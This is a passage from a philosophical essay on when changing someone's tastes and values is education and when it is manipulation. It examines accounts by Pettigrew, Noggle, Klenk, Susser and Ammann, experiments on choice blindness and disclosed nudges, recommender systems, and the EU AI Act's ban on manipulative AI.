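Elsa and the boy give the same answers at both times, so a rule based only on these answers cannot approve of his lessons and condemn her conversion. If there is a moral difference between piano practice and the cult, as nearly everyone thinks, it must lie in something else, such as what the parents did or what the boy gained.

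Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offers a way to settle disagreements between selves without simply siding with one of them. He proposes that people making a decision take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. With only two selves, the value of a change is:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are how much the earlier and later selves value the change, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose the earlier Elsa rates life in the cult at −6 compared with life outside, and the later Elsa rates it at +9. With equal weights, the weighted average is +1.5, which favours joining. If the earlier self has a weight of 0.7, the average is −1.5, which counts against joining.

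Pettigrew allows different people to set different weights, and someone might reasonably give more weight to selves who are more like their present self. This would count against the cult, since the later Elsa has little in common with the earlier one, but it would count equally against giving up a deep prejudice. A more fervent later self also raises the average. If the cult raised the later Elsa's rating from +9 to +15, the average would be +0.3 even with 0.7 of the weight on her earlier self. And someone has to put both selves' ratings on the same scale, which is hard when one of them feels rapture and the other has never felt it.

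Pettigrew meant his proposal as guidance for people making their own decisions, and it is sensible for that purpose. Someone deciding whether to move abroad ought to consider what they will care about when they get there. The proposal works much less well as a check on outsiders who can choose which later self's values will be counted.

Economists have studied a related conflict in people who struggle with self-control. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) traces this work to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1978 about problems such as giving up smoking. Each morning a smoker may want to quit, and each evening he may want a cigarette. Both desires keep returning, so he can compare them and make plans, whereas Elsa's earlier self may never come back.

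Researchers who train AI systems on people's moral judgements face the same choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers using people's latest preferences, their earlier ones or a combination, and concludes that the right approach depends on what caused the preferences to change.

It may help to ask people about causes directly, since they also care how their preferences form. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), people usually welcome changes they start themselves by gaining knowledge or experience. They can answer questions about methods before they know what the new taste will be like. Elsa could have said she didn't want anyone to drug her into anything, and learning more about jazz would not have changed that. The boy objects mainly to being bored, and he might well stop objecting if he knew what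 he would later be able to play.

We can also ask the later self to judge the same method when it is used on strangers. Elsa may be glad that her cult drugged her, but she might be appalled by a cult that used the same drugs to make people love golf. If so, her own conversion fails a standard she holds. A cult could get around this check by teaching its members to approve of drugging people in general, but it would at least have to change more of their beliefs.

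### Whether people can report what they endorse

All of this assumes that people can tell us what they prefer and why. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has been given something other than what one chose, cast doubt on this. In the original 2005 study, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. According to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, the 120 participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches immediately and mentioned about 10 per cent more in retrospect. For the rest, they typically gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

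Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried the trick in a supermarket in 2010. They asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to say which of each they preferred. Each jar had a compartment at both ends, so an experimenter could secretly turn it over and offer the other jam or tea. When shoppers sampled their supposed favourite again and explained their choice, they detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

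A false report might do no harm if people went back to their real preferences afterwards. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they do. Forty participants chose between the faces in 15 pairs, and for three pairs per person the experimenter swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants rated both faces in certain pairs, chose again from all the pairs with no swaps, and finally rated each face by itself.

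Participants chose the same face the second time in 93.3 per cent of cases when there had been no switch, but in only 56.6 per cent after a switch. When they hadn't detected the switch, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not. In the final ratings, they preferred their original choice by an average of 1.2 points out of 10 when there had been no switch and 0.2 points when there had.

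Johansson and colleagues decided at random which choices to reverse, so this is good evidence that people can like something more because they believe they chose it. The comparison between detected and undetected switches is weaker evidence, since people may be quicker to notice a switch when they already had a strong preference. Attractiveness judgements made in four seconds are also very different from a settled love of jazz. But the same group has reported choice blindness for moral judgements about currently debated topics, and an effect on voting intentions a week before a national election.

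Other psychologists doubt that participants are as blind as they seem. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested 64 people on a computer, using photographs in one experiment and faces in another. They switched the result in 8 of 30 trials and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants often failed to report switches that they later identified, and their pupils widened in switched trials whether or not they had reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people notice the switch but hesitate to mention it. Social pressure seems to matter, since *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, found in three experiments that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

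The pupil measurements are less conclusive than Grassi and colleagues suggest. A widening pupil shows that something registered, but the person may not have known what. Some comparisons also involved few people. In the first experiment, only 11 contributed data for switches that they reported neither at the time nor afterwards. But even if Grassi and colleagues are right, their explanation gives another reason to doubt reported endorsement. It would mean that people knowingly defend choices they didn't make because contradicting an experimenter is awkward, and contradicting a cult leader is presumably harder.

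More careful reflection doesn't necessarily help. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked between 1st and 44th. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In another experiment, students who analysed their reasons when choosing college courses also moved away from expert opinion.

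Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student may prefer a sweeter one. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues instead measured how satisfied students were with a choice weeks after making it. Students looked at several posters, some of famous paintings and others humorous, and chose one to take home. In the control group, 5 per cent chose a humorous poster, compared with 36 per cent of those who had first described their reasons for liking or disliking the posters. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a Monet is pleasant to live with, and Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons seize on whatever is easy to put into words, and that their original feelings return later.

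Both were small studies of students reacting to things they had only just encountered, so they don't show that reflection misleads people about tastes they have had for years. Someone who has learned what to listen for in jazz can also describe it better than a beginner can describe jam. But the poster study suggests that it is worth asking people again after they have had some time to themselves. The students had three weeks at home with nobody asking them for reasons. Elsa's approval would be good evidence only of the cult's skill until she had spent much longer than that away from the cult and free of its drugs.

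## Whether the influence engages a person's reason

Dworkin would disregard Elsa's approval because the cult manipulated her into giving it, so he needs a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on approval. On the usual definition, manipulators bypass or interfere with a person's capacity to weigh reasons, while educators engage it. This definition fits the extreme cases well, since the cult drugged Elsa, while Daniel kept thinking about what he heard. But most influence on taste falls between these extremes, and much of it involves hardly any reasoning.

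### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, starts from some everyday tactics. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, warn her that her friends will reject her, or sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation. (Philosophers of free will often use the word for something more drastic, the reprogramming of most of a person's mind, and Elsa's conversion is closer to that.)

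Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad, depending on what "bypasses" means. If it means that reasoning plays no part at all, only methods like hypnosis and conditioning qualify, and none of Irving's tactics do, because Tonya can think about all of them. If it means that the influence works by something other than reasons, too much qualifies. A gruesome picture of a smoker's lungs may give a smoker no new information, and dressing up for a first date is poor evidence of how someone usually looks, but neither seems manipulative. We could reply that emotions are part of reasoning, so the picture does engage the smoker's reason. But then we would need a way to identify which appeals to emotion engage reason, and the definition was meant to provide one. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence, but that would exclude nagging,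 which is done openly.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful. If Hansel knows it is Gretel's turn to choose a restaurant but sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve, he manipulates her.

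On Noggle's account, no method is manipulative in itself. According to an old story, B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle counts this as manipulation, because Skinner had no reason to want to be there. But if a psychologist uses conditioning to give patients desires that fit the patients' own beliefs about what they have reason to do, Noggle considers it therapy and calls it "non-rational counselling". A music teacher who relies on repetition and praise could be doing something similar.

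Noggle uses the influencer's idea of the norms, not the target's. He wants manipulation to resemble lying, which depends on whether speakers believe what they say. Another philosopher offered him the sincere advertiser as a counterexample, and he accepts that such an advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone. By the same reasoning, if the leader of Elsa's cult sincerely believed that everyone ought to worship jazz, he didn't manipulate her. Noggle could still condemn the drugs and the coercion on other grounds. But his test doesn't settle what Dworkin needed to know, whether Elsa's approval counts for anything, because that can't depend on whether the leader meant well.

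Trickery also doesn't explain nagging or peer pressure, so some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example, in which a patient takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, and he could say no, but it would be awkward. Such pressure is better at changing what people do than what they like. A woman may keep her opera subscription for years to avoid disappointing her friends and be bored at every performance. The pressure can still change her taste indirectly, by keeping her going long enough for something else to change it.

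Many philosophers now say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which covers the examples but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both cause people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure makes them give in against their better judgement. The doctor's patient is a problem for this proposal, because he may sensibly decide that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth taking a pill.

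Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, denies that manipulation has an exact definition. He thinks we call an influence manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating someone like a machine, for example by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, concealing what is going on or producing effects they don't want. Elsa's conversion has nearly all of these features and an ordinary piano lesson has few. Finley, whose love of jazz came from a recommender system, is somewhere in the middle. Cohen's account explains why people disagree about Finley but doesn't help them agree. Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, which is to find the feature of an influence that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In disputes about taste, the complaint is often that the influence gave people no reasons.

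### Manipulating people with good reasons

Giving people reasons may not be enough to avoid manipulating them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones keeps quoting Scripture when he argues for his policies. His listeners infer that he is like them, which they regard as a reason to vote for him. Gorin thinks Jones has manipulated them, although the plan works only because they can draw inferences.

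The case refutes the claim that manipulators must bypass reason. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that they must either bypass reason or subvert it (prevent it from working properly), because Jones has led the voters to a false conclusion about himself. Gorin uses other cases against the weaker claim. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you only sound arguments and good advice to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In another, a candidate cares only about global warming but campaigns on whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones. He concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

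These cases are less convincing than the first. We might say that the would-be liar was preparing to manipulate you but never did. The other candidate's voters reasoned well about her policies, but most of them opposed her plans on emissions and didn't know how much those plans mattered to her.

Still, something similar can happen with taste. Suppose an art dealer has a warehouse full of one painter's work. She gives talks that help people notice how well he handles light, and they buy his paintings because they now enjoy the light. Everything she points out is there in the paintings. Her customers have learned something, and it would be harsh to say she manipulated them merely because she made money. But they might reasonably wonder what she would have told them if the paintings had been bad.

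### Why argument is a poor model for teaching taste

No argument can make someone enjoy a string quartet or see what Sibley's critic sees in a drawing. Aesthetic judgements seem to rest on perception, yet people give reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) lists this tension among the standing problems of aesthetics.

Much good teaching doesn't offer reasons. Parents sing to their children, and the children join in. A violin teacher plays a phrase, and the pupil copies it. A man goes to a second concert because his friend clearly loved the first. If every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, the parents, the teacher and the friend would all be acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general form of this conclusion radical and says few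 people would accept it.

One way to avoid it is to say that such teaching is manipulative but often harmless. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that the setting can remove this presumption. People who go to a play expect the playwright to work on their emotions, and people who enrol in a music course presumably expect some enthusiasm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers to her and makes her better at thinking critically. If that is right, manipulation can sometimes serve a person's autonomy. But the word "manipulative" would then apply to both the music teacher and the cult, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

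Another defence is that some influence on taste is unavoidable, as it is for a platform that has to show its users something. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how choices appear that steer people towards better ones) often argue the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door just before their job interviews. Similarly, the platform isn't free to show its users whatever will change them most profitably.

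### Requiring attention to the work

A better repair draws on the view that educating taste improves perception. It requires that a person's taste change through attention to features of the work itself, so enthusiasm, imitation and repetition are acceptable as ways of getting people to listen.

Nguyen's *Debunking Taste* gives this idea some support. It discusses attempts to explain people's tastes away, such as telling someone that they like jazz only because they are a pretentious hipster. Nguyen points out that a judgement can have a history and still be right, so the explanation has to show that the taste arose from a process that had nothing to do with aesthetic value. He recalls becoming convinced that his professed affection for a band was due to peer pressure, and seeing how shallow it was. He thinks that a love of Beethoven's late quartets is much harder to explain away if it arises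 from close and detailed perception of the music.

A charismatic teacher's influence can meet the requirement for some students and not for others. Suppose students adore a teacher who loves Schubert. Some of them start listening closely because of her and soon have favourite passages that she never mentioned. Others only enjoy belonging to her circle. She gave them all the same lectures, so applying the requirement to each student doesn't settle whether her teaching was acceptable. She can at least make it more likely that they listen for themselves by asking what they hear before she describes the music.

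Celebrity endorsements usually engage a person's reason less. If a film star advertises a whisky and her fans come to like it because it makes them feel closer to her, they would have liked any other whisky she advertised. But a fan might also buy a bottle out of curiosity and discover that he enjoys its smoky taste. In that case the star did no more than a friend does by recommending a book, except that she was paid and didn't know what he would like. It also matters whether the celebrity knows the subject. A famous cellist's praise for a recording of a cello concerto is some evidence that it is worth hearing.

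Background music in a shop most clearly fails the requirement that an influence engage a person's reason. Suppose a wine merchant plays French accordion music and sells more French wine as a result. Customers learn nothing about the wine from the music, and their taste may not have changed either. But if, after years of this, they come to prefer French wine because they associate it with pleasant afternoons in the shop, that change in taste is illegitimate under the requirement.

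A change of taste can be legitimate even if it doesn't come from attention to the work. A woman may love a plain hymn because her grandmother used to sing it, and nothing is wrong with that. Attention to the work is a better test of whether somebody has been educated. If the wine shop did anything objectionable, it must be something the grandmother didn't do, such as arranging the association for profit. Berleant (2015), in *The Co-optation of Sensibility and the Subversion of Beauty*, complains that commerce appropriates and exploits people's taste in largely hidden ways, which applies to the merchant but not to the grandmother.

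Attention to the work isn't enough either. The art dealer could talk only about the light in her paintings and never mention that the figures are badly drawn. Her customers would attend to real features, but only the ones she chose. On Noggle's account, she manipulates them if she thinks the drawing matters more than the light and is trying to keep them from thinking about it.

### Klenk on not caring about reasons

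The dealer arouses suspicion because she might say anything that sold paintings. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk bases his definition of manipulation on this kind of suspicion. He thinks manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. They needn't intend to lead anyone astray. This definition covers people who sulk or nag, and also a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because such arguments win votes. Klenk compares manipulation to what Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech without regard for the truth.

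Klenk states the definition using two conditionals:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. If the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

On Klenk's definition, the influencer manipulates the target if either of these conditionals is false. The first expresses his idea well. The second is false of a conscientious teacher whose explanation happens to confuse her pupil, so the definition wrongly counts her as a manipulator. The second also fails to handle the example for which Klenk introduces it, in which someone can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks that this person could still manipulate Spock, but both conditionals are true in the example, so his definition implies that the person could not. It would be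 better to keep only the first conditional and treat it as a sign of what the influencer cares about.

Klenk's account suits the teaching of taste because he thinks reasons can be revealed without argument. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason, as long as it makes the person more likely to recognize the reason and respond to it. So a violin teacher isn't manipulating her pupil when she sways as she plays to help him feel where the phrase is going, but she would be if she swayed only because pupils book more lessons when they find her captivating.

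Klenk doesn't require influencers to be selfless. He says that someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine needn't care about the goals of everybody who reads it. Likewise, the art dealer may want to empty her warehouse, as long as she wants people to buy the paintings because they see what is good about them. Klenk also doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and he suggests that this becomes less acceptable as the children grow up. That is sensible in the case of the boy whose parents make him practise the piano. He may simply have to do it at six, but by sixteen his parents owe him some idea of what the practice is for.

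### Choosing methods only by the reaction they produce

An influencer that selects its methods only by the reaction they produce fails Klenk's first conditional by design. Suppose a music service wants its subscribers to play more string quartets. It tries out a listening guide and keeps it because plays go up. If flattering subscribers about their sophistication worked slightly better, it would use flattery instead. Everyone who has used the guide may now hear more in the quartets, but the service didn't choose it for that reason.

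Inspecting the methods such an influencer currently uses therefore can't show that it isn't manipulative. We would have to find out what it does when the most effective method isn't the one that reveals reasons, for example by offering the service a choice between the guide and a flattering message that gets 5 per cent more plays. Klenk suggests that causal models could help to identify manipulation in roughly this way, by comparing the methods an influencer chooses with the reason-revealing methods it could have chosen.

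A comedian who tries out new lines in small clubs and keeps the ones that get a laugh isn't necessarily indifferent in Klenk's sense. Laughter is her best evidence that a line is funny, and on some views being funny is just making people laugh. Most comedians would also refuse to pipe recorded laughter into the room, even if it made the audience laugh more, so they have some standard besides the volume of the laughter and aren't indifferent. A comedian who would gladly use the recording is indifferent, even if she never gets the chance.

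It is less clear whether an automatic process can manipulate anyone. Noggle's definition requires an intention to lead someone astray, and a process that just keeps whatever works has no view of how people should respond to quartets. Klenk's first conditional can be true or false of such a process, but he wrote about people, and it is odd to accuse software of not caring. We can more naturally say that the people who gave it a goal measured only by reactions didn't care, or didn't think about it.

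One could try to limit the system to methods that reveal reasons. Spock is fairly safe from a schemer who can send him only proofs, whatever the schemer's motives. But nobody can draw up a list of such methods for taste, because the same enthusiasm or repetition may lead one listener to engage with the music and give another only a warm feeling. Even if the system were limited to listening guides, a service that selected them by number of plays would end up choosing a flattering guide over an accurate one whenever flattery led to more plays.

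A process that ignores quality can still leave someone with a taste worth having. Finley's platform didn't recommend jazz because it was good, and Nguyen says that this kind of origin can discredit a taste. But if Finley now hears a great deal in the music, learning how the platform chose its videos is unlikely to spoil it. Nguyen suggests that arguments about the origins of our tastes may undermine our dismissals more than our loves. When he was twenty he loved Beethoven and Dostoevsky, and somebody pointed out that his shelves held only white authors of European descent. The criticism gave him no reason to stop reading Dostoevsky, but it did give him a reason to read other authors too. Finley has a similar reason to try some of the music that the platform never recommended.

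## Transparency and the ability to turn back

Klenk's definition of manipulation depends on whether influencers care about giving people reasons, and the people they influence can seldom tell. People can more easily find out what somebody is doing to them and whether they can stop it. Some philosophers therefore require influence to be open, and others require that the person be able to turn back. Elsa's conversion to jazz meets neither requirement, because she didn't know in advance that the cult would drug her and could do little about it once the drugs were working.

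### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open. For example, a robber with a gun wants the victim to know about the threat.

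Susser and colleagues think hiddenness matters because people can usually allow for an influence they know about. If a wine shop plays accordion music to sell French wine, customers can take this into account only if they realize what the shop is doing. A manipulator can influence people covertly by lying, but also by playing on their emotions or on biases in their thinking. Susser and colleagues don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels are open and help shoppers think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, although the benefits might justify this.

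The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are just as open, and people often give in to guilt trips they recognize. The teenager is also a counterexample to Radim Belohrad's suggestion that manipulators hide their intentions, even if they don't hide their methods.

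Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They would call someone who often makes such attempts manipulative, but would say he has manipulated a person only if that person was unaware of it. Their reply doesn't fit the teenager, who never tries to hide anything and may well get the phone.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe two other ways to defend the definition. A defender could classify guilt trips and pressure as coercion, which removes the counterexamples but stretches the word "coercion" to cover a teenager's nagging. Or they could say that people may know something in one sense and not in another. For example, someone enthralled by a first date may know that the other person is flattering them and still be swayed by it.

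The second defence is more relevant to taste, because many people who watch recommended videos for hours know roughly how the platform works. But it undermines the reason for caring about hiddenness. Philosophers who reject the hiddenness requirement point out that many biases are just as powerful when people know about them. If so, knowing about an influence doesn't always give people control over it.

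Hidden influence on taste can also be harmless. Suppose a teacher quietly plays a Bartók quartet every day while her pupils draw, for a month before their first lesson on it. She does this because people tend to like music more once it is familiar, but the pupils don't notice. She has probably manipulated them by Susser and colleagues' definition, yet few parents would complain.

The philosopher Alan Strudler gives a more helpful description of manipulation, as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. The teacher could tell her pupils what she was doing, and the quartet would presumably still become familiar. But if a theatre pays people to applaud from the stalls, the rest of the audience would take little notice of the applause if they knew about the payment. We can also test Strudler's version by telling people about an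 influence and seeing whether it still works.

### What a person needs to be told

An influencer can be open about some things and secretive about others. Customers in the wine shop can hear the accordion, but they may not know that it affects what they buy. If the shop put up a sign saying so, they still wouldn't know how the music affects them. The shop could explain that French music makes people think of French wine. It could also disclose whom the influence serves, perhaps by admitting that it makes its largest profit on French bottles.

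Knowing who benefits is sometimes the most useful of these. The art dealer who taught her customers to appreciate a painter's handling of light didn't hide her method, and they knew she sold paintings, but they didn't know she had a warehouse full of his work. If they had, they might have asked someone else how well he drew.

People may also be unaware of what an influence is doing to them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad legal definition of subliminal techniques. It covers cases where people don't notice the attempt to influence them, don't know how it works, or don't know how it affects their decisions or the way they form values and beliefs. Finley, who became obsessed with jazz after weeks of recommended videos, fits the last case. With a "recommended for you" label, Finley would have known that the platform was choosing the videos,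 but not that watching them for a few weeks might lead to a new passion.

### Experiments on disclosing a nudge

Luc Bovens, who suggested judging adaptive preferences by their coherence, argued in 2009 that people should be able to unmask a nudge if they want to, but that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, a government or business that disclosed its nudges would make them less effective.

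Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined the results of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Most of the studies were about defaults, options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. Researchers gave some participants a default without comment and others the same default with a message about it, then compared what the two groups chose and, in some studies, how they felt about it.

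Disclosure didn't make the nudges less effective. Participants who had read a message followed the nudge slightly more often, by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23. Disclosure had no detectable effect on other outcomes, such as whether people felt the nudge threatened their freedom. In an earlier tally of 87 tests, disclosure strengthened the nudge in 33, made no difference in 52 and weakened it in two.

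The small gain may not be real. Bruns and colleagues found no difference when they looked only at studies that included a third group with no nudge. They also tried several corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Two of these put the effect close to zero, while another raised it to 0.40. Some of the messages asked participants to help the researchers, so the participants may have been responding to the request rather than the disclosure.

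The evidence against Bovens is reasonably good for defaults, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects in the analysis. Bruns and colleagues count only two effects from outside the laboratory and the internet, both involving food, with an average of 0.02. People may follow a default because they take it as advice, and advice works just as well when it is disclosed, but other nudges might depend more on secrecy.

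What people learn may also matter. The research collection *Transparent defaulting* includes a paper arguing that a default can become more effective when people find out how it works. Trust seems to matter too, since advertising researchers have found that telling people about personalization can help a brand they trust but provoke resistance to one they don't. A cult may therefore risk little by telling recruits how it works if they already trust its leader.

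These results make it harder for a teacher or a company to defend secrecy by claiming that an influence has to be hidden to work, at least if the influence resembles a default. By Strudler's standard, most of the nudges in these studies weren't manipulative, because they worked just as well when they were disclosed.

But the same results are discouraging if we hope disclosure will protect people. If people make the same choices after reading a message, either they considered the influence and accepted it or they ignored the message, and we can't tell which from the pooled results. The studies also measured immediate responses, mostly with little at stake, not whether anyone's taste had changed a few months later. Transparency is worth requiring because it rules out influences that depend on secrecy, such as the theatre's paid applause, but it protects people much less from influences they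 can see and still find hard to resist.

### Ammann's criterion

Someone who finds an influence hard to resist needs a way to stop it. Nora Ammann, who came up with the stories of Daniel, Elsa and Finley, thinks that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it and can correct its course, which means being able to slow, halt or redirect it while it is happening.

Daniel could have stopped after any concert, but the cult took control of the process from Elsa. Ammann thinks Finley kept some control, though less than Daniel. Her criterion lets her condemn the cult without judging the music, which is useful because Elsa would now defend the music enthusiastically.

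A reader of Ammann's proposal objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous but which a person might still have good reason to cross. Ammann acknowledged the objection and accepted that her criterion would rule out some changes that people might welcome. For example, it would normally forbid someone to press a button that magically turned everyone against war. She keeps the criterion because she fears that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

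Ammann is right about the button, since nobody would have asked the people it changed. The bridge is different if the walker knows that he can't stop partway and chooses to cross. A man who has given up on opera twice might pay for ten performances in advance and ask a friend to make him go to all of them. By the sixth he may want to stop and find that he can't. But he arranged this himself, so it would be odd to say that he has lost control of his taste. Ammann also calls her proposal a starting point that needs testing against parenting and education, where people often can't stop a change whenever they like.

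### Leaving, going back and keeping other options

The ability to turn back could mean being free to leave while the change is happening, being able to recover the old taste afterwards, or still having access to other things one might come to like. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Freedom to leave matters most when a person can still judge whether to use it. If the cult keeps its doors unlocked but gives recruits a drug that removes any wish to go, none of them will leave. The freedom to leave protects recruits better if they spend time outside, with people who haven't joined, before the change is complete. It also helps if they can leave without losing much. A member whose friends, job and home all belong to the cult would lose a great deal by walking out, even if nobody tried to stop her.

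Small children can't have this freedom in full. The boy whose parents make him practise the piano would have quit after the first week. His parents can still notice how miserable he is, try another instrument or teacher, and let him decide more for himself as he grows up. They are correcting course on his behalf, which is acceptable only if they would actually do so when the lessons went badly.

People often can't recover their old taste, even after a good education. Someone who has learned to hear when a singer is flat can't decide to stop hearing it, and may never again enjoy recordings she loved as a child. A man who learns Italian loses the pleasure of hearing it as pure sound. The wine student may keep his regret about cheap wine for life. Mill wanted his judges to still be capable of both pleasures, but training often removes that ability.

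Some influences we distrust are easier to undo than good teaching. If a film star's advertisement makes a whisky seem glamorous, the glamour may disappear when the star falls out of fashion. We could also imagine a cult that changed its members' tastes with a drug and had an antidote that restored them completely. The drug's effects would be easier to reverse than those of a music degree, but the cult would still have wronged the people it drugged. A rule that every change of taste must be reversible would therefore forbid much good teaching and permit some bad influence.

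Losing a taste is less serious if other options remain. The woman who can no longer enjoy her childhood recordings can still play them, talk to people who love them and look for new music. She may regret the loss, but she isn't stuck with the taste her training gave her. Elsa's position is worse if the cult lets her hear only jazz and keeps her from meeting anyone who dislikes it. She then has nothing to compare it with and nobody to suggest she try something else.

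Access to alternatives is also a matter of degree. Finley could search for string quartets at any time, but people rarely search for things they have never heard of. If the platform fills its first page with jazz, the rest of its catalogue is available but of little use to Finley. Several sources of recommendations would protect Finley better, just as a schoolchild with parents, friends and a library is less dependent on a single teacher.

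A weaker version of the reversibility test still holds in these cases. The person should be able to stop or redirect a change of taste while they can still judge it, and should keep access to alternatives afterwards, even if the change can't be reversed. If the influencer can foresee that the person will permanently lose a pleasure, they should also say so in advance. A wine teacher could tell students in the first week that some of them will stop enjoying the bottles they buy now. Most would probably stay, and those who left would have a good reason.

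Meeting this standard doesn't prove that the influence was good. A wine course could let its students leave whenever they liked and encourage them to drink whatever they wanted at home, but still teach them nonsense.

### What the European Union prohibits

European law includes some of these ideas. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of artificial intelligence outright, and Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

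1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially.
3. The system does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

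The Act entered into force in August 2024. Radel-Cormann (2025) reports in *Prohibited AI practices* that this prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which set out how it interprets the bans but aren't binding. According to Radel-Cormann, the guidelines connect the ban on manipulation with European media law because the ban helps to prevent harmful advertising that uses AI.

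Despite the word "purposefully", the ban covers effects as well as aims, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. This matters for a system that keeps whatever methods get the best reaction, since its designers may not know which ones it has kept.

A change of taste alone doesn't breach Article 5(1)(a). Finley's new passion for jazz harmed nobody, so the ban wouldn't apply even if the platform had used hidden techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticized the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 because it protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. They argue that a system could distort someone's preferences now and harm their behaviour only much later, when it would be difficult to connect the two. They propose that the law expressly ban AI systems that purposefully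 and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

The final Act didn't adopt this proposal. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* still describes the ban as one on strategies that materially distort users' behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had also asked Parliament to widen a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities so that it covered psychological traits in general, such as suggestibility. Parliament's text mentioned personality traits, but the final Act refers only to age, disability and social or economic situation.

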